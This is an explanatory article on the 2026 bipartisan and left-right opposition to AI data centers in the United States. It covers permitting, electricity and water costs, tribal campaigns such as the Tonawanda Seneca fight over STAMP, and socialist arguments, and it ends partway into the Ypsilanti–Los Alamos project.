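# The left-right coalition against AI data centers in the United States, 2026

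## The building boom and the complaints opponents share

In 2026, Americans with very different politics opposed the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Anarchists, socialists, union activists, Indigenous organizers and people who had voted for Donald Trump often turned out against the same project. Journalists and organizers call this a left-right coalition, a term that covers everyone from people who plan a campaign together to people who have never met but oppose the same data center.

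A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models. A hyperscale data center is a very large one that often draws as much electricity as a city. According to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026), the development firm Natelli Investments planned a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, with six buildings about 70 feet tall on about 190 acres. An American household draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so at full load the campus would have used about as much power as 200,000 homes. Natelli withdrew its applications early in 2026, citing changes to the zoning ordinance. Residents had also protested and petitioned against the plan.

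AI is the reason for the current boom. To train a model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months on enormous amounts of text and images. It then needs more chips to run the finished model for users. The chips sit close together, draw far more power than ordinary servers and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the operator has to remove with fans, water or both. *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan*, by Teirstein and Yoder, puts the AI-related spending of four technology companies at $670 billion for 2026. By October, the expected total for the country's largest technology companies had passed $800 billion, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

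### Who approves a project

No single authority approves a data center. Most permits are local, so even a supportive White House has limited control over delays, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a survey of disputes up to March 2025.

A developer usually starts with zoning, the local rules on what can be built where. If the land is reserved for farming or homes, the developer asks for a rezoning. A planning or zoning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, which the elected city council or county board may ignore when it votes. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the council approved the zoning two months later. Elected boards can also rewrite the rules. Peculiar, Missouri, ended a $1.5 billion project in October 2024 by removing data centers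 from its zoning ordinance. Opponents have also tried to remove officials who support a project. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had backed a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the following month.

Zoning approval doesn't settle how a data center will get its electricity. A large site often needs a new substation and new transmission lines, which give opponents a second chance to object. In Fairfax County, Virginia, Starwood Capital won initial approval for a $165 million data center in September 2024, and neighbors turned their attention to the substation and lines that the utility would have to build near their homes. State utility commissions set the retail rates that households pay, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, so neither may take responsibility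 for the cost of grid upgrades. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, consumer advocates from five states complained in July 2026 that a FERC order on very large new customers had not settled who was responsible for that cost.

States can also require an environmental review, grant or withhold tax incentives, and impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new approvals or construction. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. By September, some local and state officials were restricting data centers before anyone had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Opponents who lose at every other stage can still sue. By March 2025, activist groups had filed at least three lawsuits against the $24.7 billion Digital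 Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, after the county had approved the rezoning.

### An activist's account of the alliance

On June 5, 2026, the left-wing nonprofit news site Truthout published Paul Messersmith-Glavin's *Everybody Hates Data Centers*. Messersmith-Glavin reported that anarchists, union members, Indigenous organizers and disillusioned Trump supporters were working against the same projects, sometimes with a degree of coordination. He argued that the left should use this contact to win over some of those Trump supporters.

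He interviewed four people. Krystal Two Bulls organizes for Honor the Earth, a national Indigenous group. Grandell "Bird" Hallett Logan speaks for the Tonawanda Seneca Nation in its opposition to a data center in western New York. Nathan Kim belongs to the graduate employees' union at the University of Michigan, and Samantha Stewart lives in nearby Ypsilanti Township. Kim and Stewart oppose the same planned facility there.

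None of the four is a Trump voter, and everything the article says about Trump supporters comes from their allies on the left. Stewart, for example, recalls knocking on doors behind "Trump yard signs" and finding people who hated the project. Messersmith-Glavin also writes as a participant. He refers to the left as "we," hopes to turn local anger into opposition to capitalism, and includes no reply from a developer or a utility. The article is good evidence of what a few organizers in Michigan and New York saw and wanted, but weak evidence of what conservative opponents think or how often the two sides cooperate elsewhere.

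### How much opposition there is

Most journalists get their national numbers from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs. By its count, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Rogelberg reported that it found 833 active opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March, more than double the 396 it found three months earlier. The next quarterly count rose only to 843, with groups in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

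A "group" in these counts may be very small. Data Center Watch counted neighbors with a social media page and no legal structure as well as Sierra Club chapters. It also included groups that oppose only a power plant or a transmission line, if their opposition could hold back data centers. Its first survey covered only 28 states, so part of the later geographic spread may come from a wider search.

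Under Data Center Watch's 2025 definitions, a project is blocked if local authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it in response to opposition, and delayed if it is still active but has lost time to reviews, lawsuits or changes of plan. Delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion in the first survey. Of the $18 billion in blocked projects, $14 billion came from one campus near Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later Tract announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. The first project still counts as blocked because Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project.

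The survey came with a warning that blaming local opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because power supply, regulation and market conditions also stop projects. The consultancy Exponent (2025) made the same objection and noted that permitting or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data instead of publishing them, which makes the newer totals hard to check. It has also described the first quarter of 2026 as roughly equal to all of 2025, but its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* had put the 2025 total at $156 billion or more, which makes the quarter about five sixths of the year.

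Two other trackers offer a partial check. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media through its research service, and counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that community opposition stopped (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) breaks Relae's third-quarter count into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers.

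| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | No figure given | At least $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Canceled | No figure given | About $130 billion |
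| Relae, via McLaren | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's total is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap considers even its own figure an undercount, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. All these sums are announced investment that developers would have spent over several years, so they cannot be subtracted directly from the $800 billion that companies expected to spend in 2026. The trackers agree that opposition now stops projects regularly. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation, and Relae's count rose to 16, from seven in the same quarter of 2025.

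### Electricity bills

Higher power bills are among the most common complaints, but the evidence for this complaint varies widely by region. The evidence is strongest where PJM Interconnection runs the grid, in all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia, the center of the industry.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. How much it buys depends on a forecast of demand. When the forecast rises and supply is short, the price goes up for all the capacity in the auction, whoever caused the increase. Forecast demand from data centers grew from about 7,900 megawatts to about 21,500 over four auctions, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Monitoring Analytics calculated what the charges would have been without data centers and attributed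 $29.4 billion to them, or 46.2 percent of all capacity charges in the four auctions.

Customers have yet to pay much of that sum. The latest auction, which included $6.3 billion attributable to data centers, sets payments for the twelve months from June 1, 2028, according to *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* (Egan, 2026). Utility Dive reported that in the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor traced to data centers was for sites not yet built. If developers cancel some of them, households will have helped to pay for capacity that the region did not need. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

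Data centers have raised current prices by less than one might expect from the auction totals. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and data centers accounted for $11.11 of that, or 9.7 percent, through their effect on capacity charges. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month if its utility passed on exactly that amount. Real bills will differ, because utilities buy power under different contracts and state commissions decide how to divide the costs among customers. The estimate also omits any effect of data centers on energy prices and transmission, as Utility Dive (2026) pointed out in its account of the monitor's figures through July.

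PJM's total wholesale price rose by half between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and energy costs contributed more to the rise than capacity did. Prices averaged $191 per megawatt-hour in January. Opponents in the region can reasonably blame data centers for part of a higher bill, but not for all of it.

The industry and its allies have two replies. The first is that data centers have generally not raised retail rates, which DeCourcey and Saraswat found, except in parts of PJM, in an analysis for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group of investor-owned utilities. They blamed wholesale prices in the Northeast and wildfire costs in California. The second is that PJM has mismanaged its auctions. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that errors in PJM's model of the grid would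 cost its 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Data center demand and auction errors could both be raising prices, since a badly designed auction would make a surge in demand more expensive. Even so, the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) identified data centers as the primary driver of the current risk of a power shortage.

National figures are more favorable to the industry. After inflation, average American electricity rates rose 2.6 percent from 2024 to 2025 and were only about 3 percent above their 2019 level, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research summarized by Utility Dive (2026). Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates had risen 33 percent since 2019, which is the increase people see on their bills. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, found that prices had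 historically fallen in states with growing demand, and that a heavy presence of data centers did not appear to change the pattern. The likely reason is that utilities can spread the fixed cost of poles and wires over more sales. The paper cautioned that recent events in PJM might break the pattern. The data in Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) end in 2025, before the price surge of early 2026.

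Ypsilanti Township and the site in western New York are both outside PJM, so opponents there cannot just use the market monitor's numbers. They would need to show what their own utility plans to build and whom it will charge.

### Water

Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water, and the amounts sound enormous as annual totals. Opponents of a proposed data center in Imperial County, California, say it could use 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. That is about 712,000 gallons a day, or as much as about 2,400 households would use at 300 gallons a day each.

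Truthout reported that some hyperscale sites use as much as 5 million gallons a day, which is seven times the Imperial County estimate and would supply nearly 17,000 households. That figure is a maximum for the sites that use the most water and a poor guide to a typical one, so a resident who hears it at a hearing would learn more by asking how much water the local applicant has requested.

The industry replies that other users take far more water and that newer designs need less. Irrigated farms do use most of the water in Imperial County. Operators also promote closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid instead of letting it evaporate. Critics answer that even efficient systems can strain local supplies at the scale of an AI campus, TechSpot reported. Cooling without evaporation also usually takes more electricity, so saving water can add to complaints about power use.

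National averages cannot settle this complaint because the effect of a data center's water use depends on local conditions. A few hundred thousand gallons a day may matter little beside a large river but a great deal in a desert or a town with an old treatment plant. Evaporative cooling also uses the most water in hot weather, when other demand is high. Judging the effect requires knowing the data center's peak daily demand, its water source and the terms under which the supplier may cut it off in a drought.

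### Noise and air pollution

Cooling fans run day and night, and backup generators, mostly diesel, add to the noise when operators test them. Noise comes up repeatedly in Data Center Watch's first survey, from Goodyear to Peculiar to the suburbs of Richmond, Virginia. These entries record what residents feared before construction and include no sound measurements from working sites.

Public officials have sometimes shared residents' complaints. In Henrico County, outside Richmond, county staff and residents objected to the noise and appearance of a $500 million project proposed by DC Blox. The company withdrew its application in November 2024 and returned three months later with a plan for a single-story building of 65,000 square feet, about a third of the original size. The new building would be farther from homes and behind a self-storage facility. Noise is probably the easiest complaint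 for a developer to address, because distance, walls and quieter equipment all reduce it.

Air pollution is harder to prevent through design where a site burns its own fuel. Some developers plan on-site power plants, often fueled by natural gas, because the grid cannot connect them fast enough. These plants may spare other customers part of the cost of new supply, but they release exhaust close to neighbors, and Data Center Watch expected such projects to attract additional opposition for that reason. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent data center ban that includes air quality in its text. National estimates of the damage are less certain. Rogelberg mentions a projection of $25 billion a year in environmental and public health costs from AI infrastructure but does not name the study, so readers cannot judge it.

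### Tax breaks

States and counties compete for data centers by waiving sales tax on equipment or reducing property tax. Conservatives object to these tax breaks more often than people on the left do, but socialists can make nearly the same argument, that a very rich company should not need help from a county budget. In South Carolina, where Republicans control the governorship and both chambers, a Republican-led bill to restrict tax incentives for data centers was in committee in June 2026. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives objected to a 40,000-acre project's tax breaks and its effect on the Great Salt Lake, according to Teirstein and Yoder.

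Developers promise tax revenue and jobs, and argue that even at a reduced rate a data center pays a county much more than the farmland it replaces. Even if that is true, the deal can be a poor one if the company would have come without the discount or the county could have held out for more. King George County, Virginia, sought better terms after its board approved a $6 billion Amazon project and a tax abatement in December 2023. Voters had meanwhile elected a new board, which voted early in 2024 to renegotiate and demanded better infrastructure and wider buffers. By March 2025 the two sides had not settled, and it was unclear whether Amazon could enforce the original agreement.

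### Secrecy

Local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from revealing the company behind a project or its terms. Truthout reported that, according to the Sierra Club, such an agreement keeps residents in western New York from learning which technology company would use the data center beside the Tonawanda Seneca reservation. When the planning commission in Culpeper County, Virginia, voted on a $12 billion rezoning in 2024, the public could only guess that the user might be Google or Meta.

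Developers defend confidentiality by saying that a famous buyer drives up the price of land and that disclosure would show competitors where a company plans to expand. This argument is reasonable while a company is still buying land for a site. It is weaker once the company asks a public body for a rezoning or a tax break, because residents then have to judge its demand for water and power without knowing its record elsewhere.

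Secrecy may also do developers more harm than good. McLaren noted that Relae listed a lack of transparency among the main trends behind the third-quarter cancellations. Rogelberg reported that residents in some towns organized before any developer had filed a plan, based only on a rumor that a data center was coming.

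## Indigenous organizers and tribal land

Indigenous organizers share most of the complaints about bills, water, noise and secrecy. Many also see data centers as the latest in a long series of projects that outsiders have built on or beside Native land without residents' consent. Krystal Two Bulls, who is Oglala Lakota and Northern Cheyenne and directs Honor the Earth, described the boom to ICT, a Native news outlet, as "layer upon layer of exploitation, of violence, of continued colonialism."

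Honor the Earth calls its campaign against data centers on Native land the "natural evolution" of its fights against pipelines in *No Data Centers on Native Land*, an appeal for donations. The group is also working with the Northern Cheyenne against a proposed data center and the accompanying nuclear projects, including uranium enrichment and waste storage. It believes developers pick rural, coal-dependent places because they expect people there to lack the money and political power to resist.

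### The count of 106 projects

Honor the Earth counts at least 106 proposed data centers on or near Native land. Truthout reported that 3,000 or more were under construction or planned nationwide, so the 106 would be about 3.5 percent of the total.

The count appears to come from the group's online tracker. *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), on the Indian law blog Turtle Talk, describes the tracker as a crowd-sourced map. A crowd-sourced total depends on who sends in reports and what they consider "near." Democracy Now!'s *Data Colonialism* says the same tracking covers "tribal and rural lands," a much broader category. The total also doesn't show how many of the projects tribal governments oppose and how many they invited.

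The tracker could also miss projects. Two Bulls said in Futurism's *Dark Deeds* that companies often approach a tribe about solar panels and then switch to a hyperscale data center. They may ask tribal leaders to sign a nondisclosure agreement before mentioning the data center, which in her view makes the leaders accountable to the company instead of their own people. The figure of 106 is therefore good evidence that many Native communities face such proposals, but it gives only a rough idea of how many do.

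### Surveillance and war

Two Bulls's broadest objection is to how AI is used. She told Truthout that generative AI is already used to watch citizens in violation of their privacy, and that the same technology is then used for military purposes. Since AI cannot run without data centers, she concludes that people who oppose this violence should resist "the entirety of the AI infrastructure."

A developer cannot answer this argument about military use with quieter fans or a better water plan. But the argument is harder to apply to a single building, because a data center may serve thousands of customers, and a nondisclosure agreement that hides the main tenant also hides whether a military agency will use the site. It is stronger where the user is known, as in Ypsilanti Township, where the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos plans to use the facility.

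### The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and STAMP

The best-documented Indigenous campaign began long before the AI boom. The Genesee County Economic Development Center, a public agency in western New York, has been developing the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) since 2004. The 1,250-acre site is in the town of Alabama, between Buffalo and Rochester. It borders the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation and is near the Big Woods, where members of the Nation hunt, fish and gather traditional medicines.

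The Nation has resisted industrial development there for about twenty years. Its spokesperson, Grandell Logan, told Truthout that noise from a data center could drive away animals and endanger the Nation's "customs and usage." In an earlier dispute over a hydrogen plant at STAMP, a man who gathers medicines in the Big Woods said he would no longer feel comfortable doing so if the project went ahead. The medicines he gathers are not readily available elsewhere in the region, according to Earthjustice's *Tonawanda Seneca Nation Petitions Court to Stop Proposed Manufacturing Megasite*.

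The Nation sued over that plant, which the company Plug Power had planned, and over a wastewater pipeline through the neighboring Iroquois National Wildlife Refuge. Orleans County also sued the county agency over the pipeline, so the Nation had a local government on its side before anyone proposed a data center. Fanelli (2025) reported that federal officials halted work on the pipeline in 2024 and that the Plug Power project was on hiatus by March 2025.

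#### The first proposal

On March 6, 2025, the county agency approved the Texas developer Stream's $6.3 billion, 900,000-square-foot data center. The agency expected 122 permanent jobs paying $80,000 to $120,000 a year and $218.4 million in local revenue, according to the press release in Video News Service's *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (2025). In return, Stream would receive $471.6 million in tax exemptions, or about $3.9 million per permanent job.

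The Nation and the Sierra Club sued on July 1. They accused the county agency of breaking the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires public bodies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Among other things, they alleged that the agency had ended its review without project specifics, according to Rochester Beacon's *STAMP project faces new legal challenge* (2025).

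In September the agency's board voted unanimously to void its approvals. Chief Roger Hill called this "a huge win," while the agency said Stream now wanted to build something larger, according to WXXI News' *Genesee County STAMP site data center on hold as expansion gets pursued* (2025). Both accounts may be true, since the lawsuit had made the old approvals risky to defend and a larger project would have needed new ones anyway. The Nation and the Sierra Club dropped the case without giving up the right to sue again.

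#### The second proposal

Stream filed its new application in December 2025 for a 2.2-million-square-foot, 500-megawatt project costing about $19 billion. It sought $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). The requested tax breaks had tripled along with the project and remained between 7 and 8 percent of the planned investment.

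Stream needs approvals from several bodies. The county agency leads the environmental review and decides on local incentives, the town planning board rules on the site plan, and the state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues environmental permits. The county agency is reviewing a project for STAMP, a park that it developed and promotes. For each new proposal there, the agency usually names itself lead reviewer again and checks the application against its existing findings, according to the Town of Alabama's *Comparative SEQR Memo* (2026). The memo calls this good practice because other agencies can comment before the decision.

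Opponents wanted a new, full environmental impact study, and the environmental coalition NY Renews urged supporters to ask the DEC to take over the review. According to a press release in Orleans Hub's *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026), the DEC had called for such a study more than six months before July 2026, but the county agency had so far refused. The disagreement matters because a review based on older findings for an industrial park may include little about effects specific to a data center, such as constant fan noise.

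The press release came from Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, a group that grew out of the Nation's campaign and includes both Nation members and non-Native people from elsewhere in the state. Their cooperation goes beyond opposing the same project, since the Council of Chiefs speaks for the Nation while the Allies organize letters, comments and monthly campaign calls in support. Logan said that some non-Native supporters join because they don't want their own county and state to keep harming Seneca customs. The Town of Alabama's *Q and A Appendix* (2026) includes an April 2026 letter in which two members of Rochester's city council made a similar argument, describing taking land without consent as a history the city was responsible for changing.

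Other residents objected for more local reasons. At a hearing on the incentives, one speaker said the wildlife refuge draws 80,000 visitors a year and asked what would happen to the buildings at the end of their useful life. Jim Joyner, who lives in the town of Alabama, wanted a less intrusive business at STAMP and a three-year moratorium on data centers, according to Orleans Hub's *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition*. By the Nation's count, opponents gave more than 17 hours of testimony and sent 3,500 written comments.

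It is harder to say whether this is a left-right coalition. The 69 organizations that asked the developers to withdraw were environmental, faith, human rights and good-government groups, according to NY Renews' *Coalition of nearly 70 organizations across NYS*. Genesee County votes heavily Republican, so some of the residents who testified probably voted for Trump. But they spoke as neighbors of the site, and the coverage identifies them by town instead of party.

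#### The state moratorium and the position in late 2026

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain state environmental permits for data centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year. Stream's project is ten times that size. The Allies welcomed the order and said it covered Stream because the DEC had not yet accepted the company's applications as complete.

The pause does not apply to approvals by local governments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The town planning board can therefore keep working on Stream's site plan, though the company still needs its state permits. In September, two months after the order, the town board in Massena, in the far north of the state, voted 3-2 to clear the way for a 635-megawatt data center, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial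 Massena Data Center* (2026). Rickert's *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* (2026) reported in October that the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribal Council, whose Akwesasne territory is close to Massena, has formally opposed hyperscale data centers on or near its land.

Stream has not given up on STAMP either. The day before Hochul signed the order, Plug Power announced that it would sell its land there to Stream for $142 million. The deal is still going ahead, but the companies have moved its closing deadline to March 31, 2027, according to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026).

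On November 11 the Nation's Council of Chiefs said that its campaign had delayed the project and no body had yet voted to approve it, but "the threat remains." *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026) reports that the chiefs asked Hochul to stop the data center permanently and end state subsidies for the whole park. In early December Stream was still pursuing the project, while a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor. Even if the data center were permanently stopped, the Nation would still have an industrial neighbor, because STAMP's first operating tenant, a $319 million Edwards Vacuum plant, opened in October.

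### How a tribe's legal position differs from that of residents

A federally recognized tribe is a government with its own laws and a direct relationship with the United States. The federal government holds much tribal land in trust, and state and local zoning rules generally do not apply there. A tribal council can therefore vote to ban data centers on that land, whereas residents elsewhere have to persuade a city or county to do so.

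Tribal sovereignty can also attract developers. A Mother Jones article quoted by The Rural Blog (2026) suggested that companies see it as a way around state regulations. Two Bulls told CALÓ News that large tracts of land and complicated jurisdiction make tribes "the perfect target."

A tribe has much less control outside its own land. STAMP borders the Tonawanda Seneca reservation but lies outside it, so the Nation has no vote on the site plan or the tax exemptions. The chiefs rely on the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, in which the United States recognized the right of the Haudenosaunee, the Nation's confederacy, to the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands. They argue that building an industrial park just upstream violates that right. Their argument depends on whether the treaty protects the Nation from harm that begins outside the reservation. The 2025 lawsuit ended before a court ruled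 on any of its claims, and the reported claims rested on state environmental law, which non-tribal groups such as the Sierra Club could also use.

Federal agencies often have to consult tribes before approving a project that could affect them, but consultation does not give tribes a veto. Seneca leaders say nobody consulted them about STAMP, while the county agency's website has a section on its consultation with the Nation. In *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, Ironcloud (2026) criticized New York's moratorium for giving the appearance of accountability without the structural change needed to secure it.

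Authority can also be divided within a reservation. In February 2026 the city of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, approved a data center that Google would operate on the Osage reservation. The developers are seeking support from the Osage Minerals Council, which controls the oil and gas beneath 1.47 million acres.

### Tribal governments that refuse data centers and those that host them

Native nations have used their authority in very different ways. Turtle Talk listed these decisions in August 2026:

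| Nation | Decision | Reason or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muscogee (Creek) Nation | Rejected a data center in November 2025 | The Nation uses the proposed site, a ranch, for its food sovereignty work |
| Seminole Nation of Oklahoma | Adopted a moratorium in March 2026 | Bars even discussions with developers, whatever the size of the data center |
| Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians | Backed a state moratorium in Michigan in May 2026 | Wants tribal consultation and studies of environmental and cultural effects first |
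| Cherokee Nation | Banned hyperscale data centers on tribally owned and trust land | Acted after a task force reported in August 2026 |
| Forest County Potawatomi Community | Has owned a data center in Milwaukee since 2013 | Sells space and cloud services |
| Navajo Nation | Runs a data center in Shiprock through its utility | Serves Navajo and outside customers |
| Hoopa Valley Tribe | Opened a data center in July 2026 | Runs the tribe's own broadband network |
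| Colusa Indian Community | Announced an AI and energy campus in March 2026 | Plans more than 100 megawatts of on-site generation |

These decisions only partly conflict. The Potawatomi data center cost $33 million, a tiny fraction of the STAMP proposal's cost, and the Hoopa data center is not hyperscale. A nation could run either one and still ban hyperscale projects, as the Cherokee Nation has. Colusa's plan conflicts most clearly with the other decisions, because the community is seeking the AI industry that other nations are trying to keep out.

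The case for hosting data centers on tribal land rests on income and ownership. The Payne Institute's *The Future of AI Runs Through Indian Country* argues that Native nations have the land, energy, water rights and legal authority that developers need, and should join the boom as full partners. It concedes that only a few nations could finance a large project alone. The Next Web's *AI’s land rush is reaching Native American reservations* lists energy sales, ownership stakes and jobs among the possible benefits.

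Activists reply that the promised benefits rarely arrive. Stream's first proposal included 122 permanent jobs, so employment seems a weak reason to host a data center, but a tribe could still earn money by owning part of the business or selling it electricity. Ownership would not satisfy Two Bulls, who objects to generative AI because of surveillance and war, no matter who owns the building. The Sault Ste. Marie resolution leaves more room for agreement because it calls for a pause until tribes have a formal say.

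## Anarchists and socialists, and the campaign in Ypsilanti

Many anarchists and socialists share Krystal Two Bulls's objections to surveillance and war, but their main argument is about ownership. They see data centers as the physical base of an economy that a few companies control.

### The anti-capitalist case

Andrea Crooms, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the country's largest socialist organization, used to run the environment department of Prince George's County, Maryland. In *The Cloud is Material*, Crooms argues that the word "cloud" hides something "profoundly material." AI, cloud computing and digital surveillance all depend on buildings that use land, power, water and billions of dollars in public subsidies.

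Whoever owns the data centers has a large say in what the machines do. In Truthout, Messersmith-Glavin raised concerns about jobs, the climate, surveillance and war. Companies replace factory and office workers with AI, armed forces already use it to choose targets, and its demand for electricity makes it harder to stop burning fossil fuels. Anti-capitalists trace all of these problems to owners keeping the profits while workers, neighbors and people in war zones suffer the harm and have no vote. NationofChange's *10 reasons to resist AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon that corporations and "their government co-conspirators" use in a class war.

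Data centers also harm some places more than others. Unicorn Riot's *Data Centers, the Climate Crisis, and Community Defense* describes Colossus, a data center in Memphis that relies on 35 unpermitted gas turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI built it a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood where the median income is $37,000. Activists call this environmental racism because companies put pollution where people have the least money and political influence to stop it.

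Data centers are also the part of the AI industry that ordinary people can most easily obstruct. A company loses almost nothing when one person stops using its chatbot, and the Ypsilanti campaigners wrote in CounterPunch's *How to Stop a Data Center* that boycotts of ChatGPT "will never be enough." But a data center needs land, water and a grid connection, so a few hundred residents may be able to delay it.

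The argument is weaker where it depends on the assumption that nobody needs the new capacity. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the build-out profitable. That shows how large the financial risk is, but not that the build-out will fail. Someone could also accept every complaint about private ownership and still want data centers built under public ownership, a question on which anarchists and democratic socialists disagree.

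### Anarchists and democratic socialists

Anarchists want to abolish the state as well as capitalism because they think both let a few people rule everyone else. They see examples of this in the data center boom, where public officials grant tax breaks, sign nondisclosure agreements and send the police when protesters get in the way. Anarchists therefore favor leaderless organizations and direct action, in which people obstruct a project themselves instead of asking officials to stop it.

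Stop the Data Center, the campaign in Ypsilanti, takes much from this tradition but doesn't follow it strictly. In *Fighting The Data Center Death Cult In Ypsilanti and Beyond* (People's Tribune, 2025), campaign members called Michigan's politicians "all too eager to sell out" to billionaires. They named Mondragon, a federation of worker-owned cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, as an inspiration. Yet although they distrust the state government, they wanted it to move the project's $100 million grant to community programs.

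Democratic socialists want working people to win control of government through elections and then bring more of the economy under public ownership. In *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (Jacobin, 2026), Liza Featherstone argues that socialists are well placed to oppose data centers because they don't depend on large donors, while tech money funds both major parties.

Her main example is a defeat in Tucson, Arizona. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a huge data center planned by the developer Beale Infrastructure. Without annexation the project could not get city water, and Beale had said it would not build in that case. But it then switched to air cooling and started construction. "We really thought we had won," said Lee Ziesche, a cochair of Tucson DSA.

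The chapter is now campaigning for a publicly owned electric utility. Tucson could refuse to supply water to Project Blue because it owned the water utility, and control of the electricity supply might have given it a second way to refuse. But a public utility could also decide to serve a data center for the revenue, so public ownership would help opponents only if they also won the elections. An anarchist might draw the opposite lesson from Tucson, where the elected council did what residents asked and the developer built anyway.

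Featherstone also points to Democratic primaries in 2026. Chris Gilmer-Hill won the nomination for a Michigan House seat in Detroit, Melat Kiros won the nomination for a seat in Congress from Denver, and Francesca Hong narrowly lost the nomination for governor of Wisconsin. Primaries like these can show that the issue helps socialists among Democrats, but they provide little evidence about Trump voters. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) looks beyond Democrats to a working-class coalition across party lines, and treats a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control of AI.

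Some socialists reject this electoral strategy. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which speaks for a small revolutionary Marxist party, warned opponents in Ypsilanti not to rely on Democratic officials and called for the "independent mobilization of the working class." Left-wing groups also distrust one another. The left-wing site CounterVortex accuses the Party for Socialism and Liberation of wanting AI to advance under Chinese instead of American control. The party's paper, Liberation News, blames private ownership for the harm and argues that the technology should benefit workers.

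### The Los Alamos project

The usual complaint about private ownership does not fit the data center in Ypsilanti Township. Its developer is the University of Michigan, a public university governed by regents elected statewide. The main user would be Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which the federal government founded in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs.

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a center for AI and high-performance computing in December 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *University of Michigan, Lab to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center*, 2024). The expected cost is now $1.25 billion. The site covers 124 acres on Textile Road, plus 20 acres for an electrical substation. Gault's *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (2026) reports that the university plans to start with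 125,000 square feet and build no more than 300,000. The center would draw 50 megawatts at first and up to 100 later, about as much as 80,000 homes use. Los Alamos would take roughly 90 percent of the computing and power capacity, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026).

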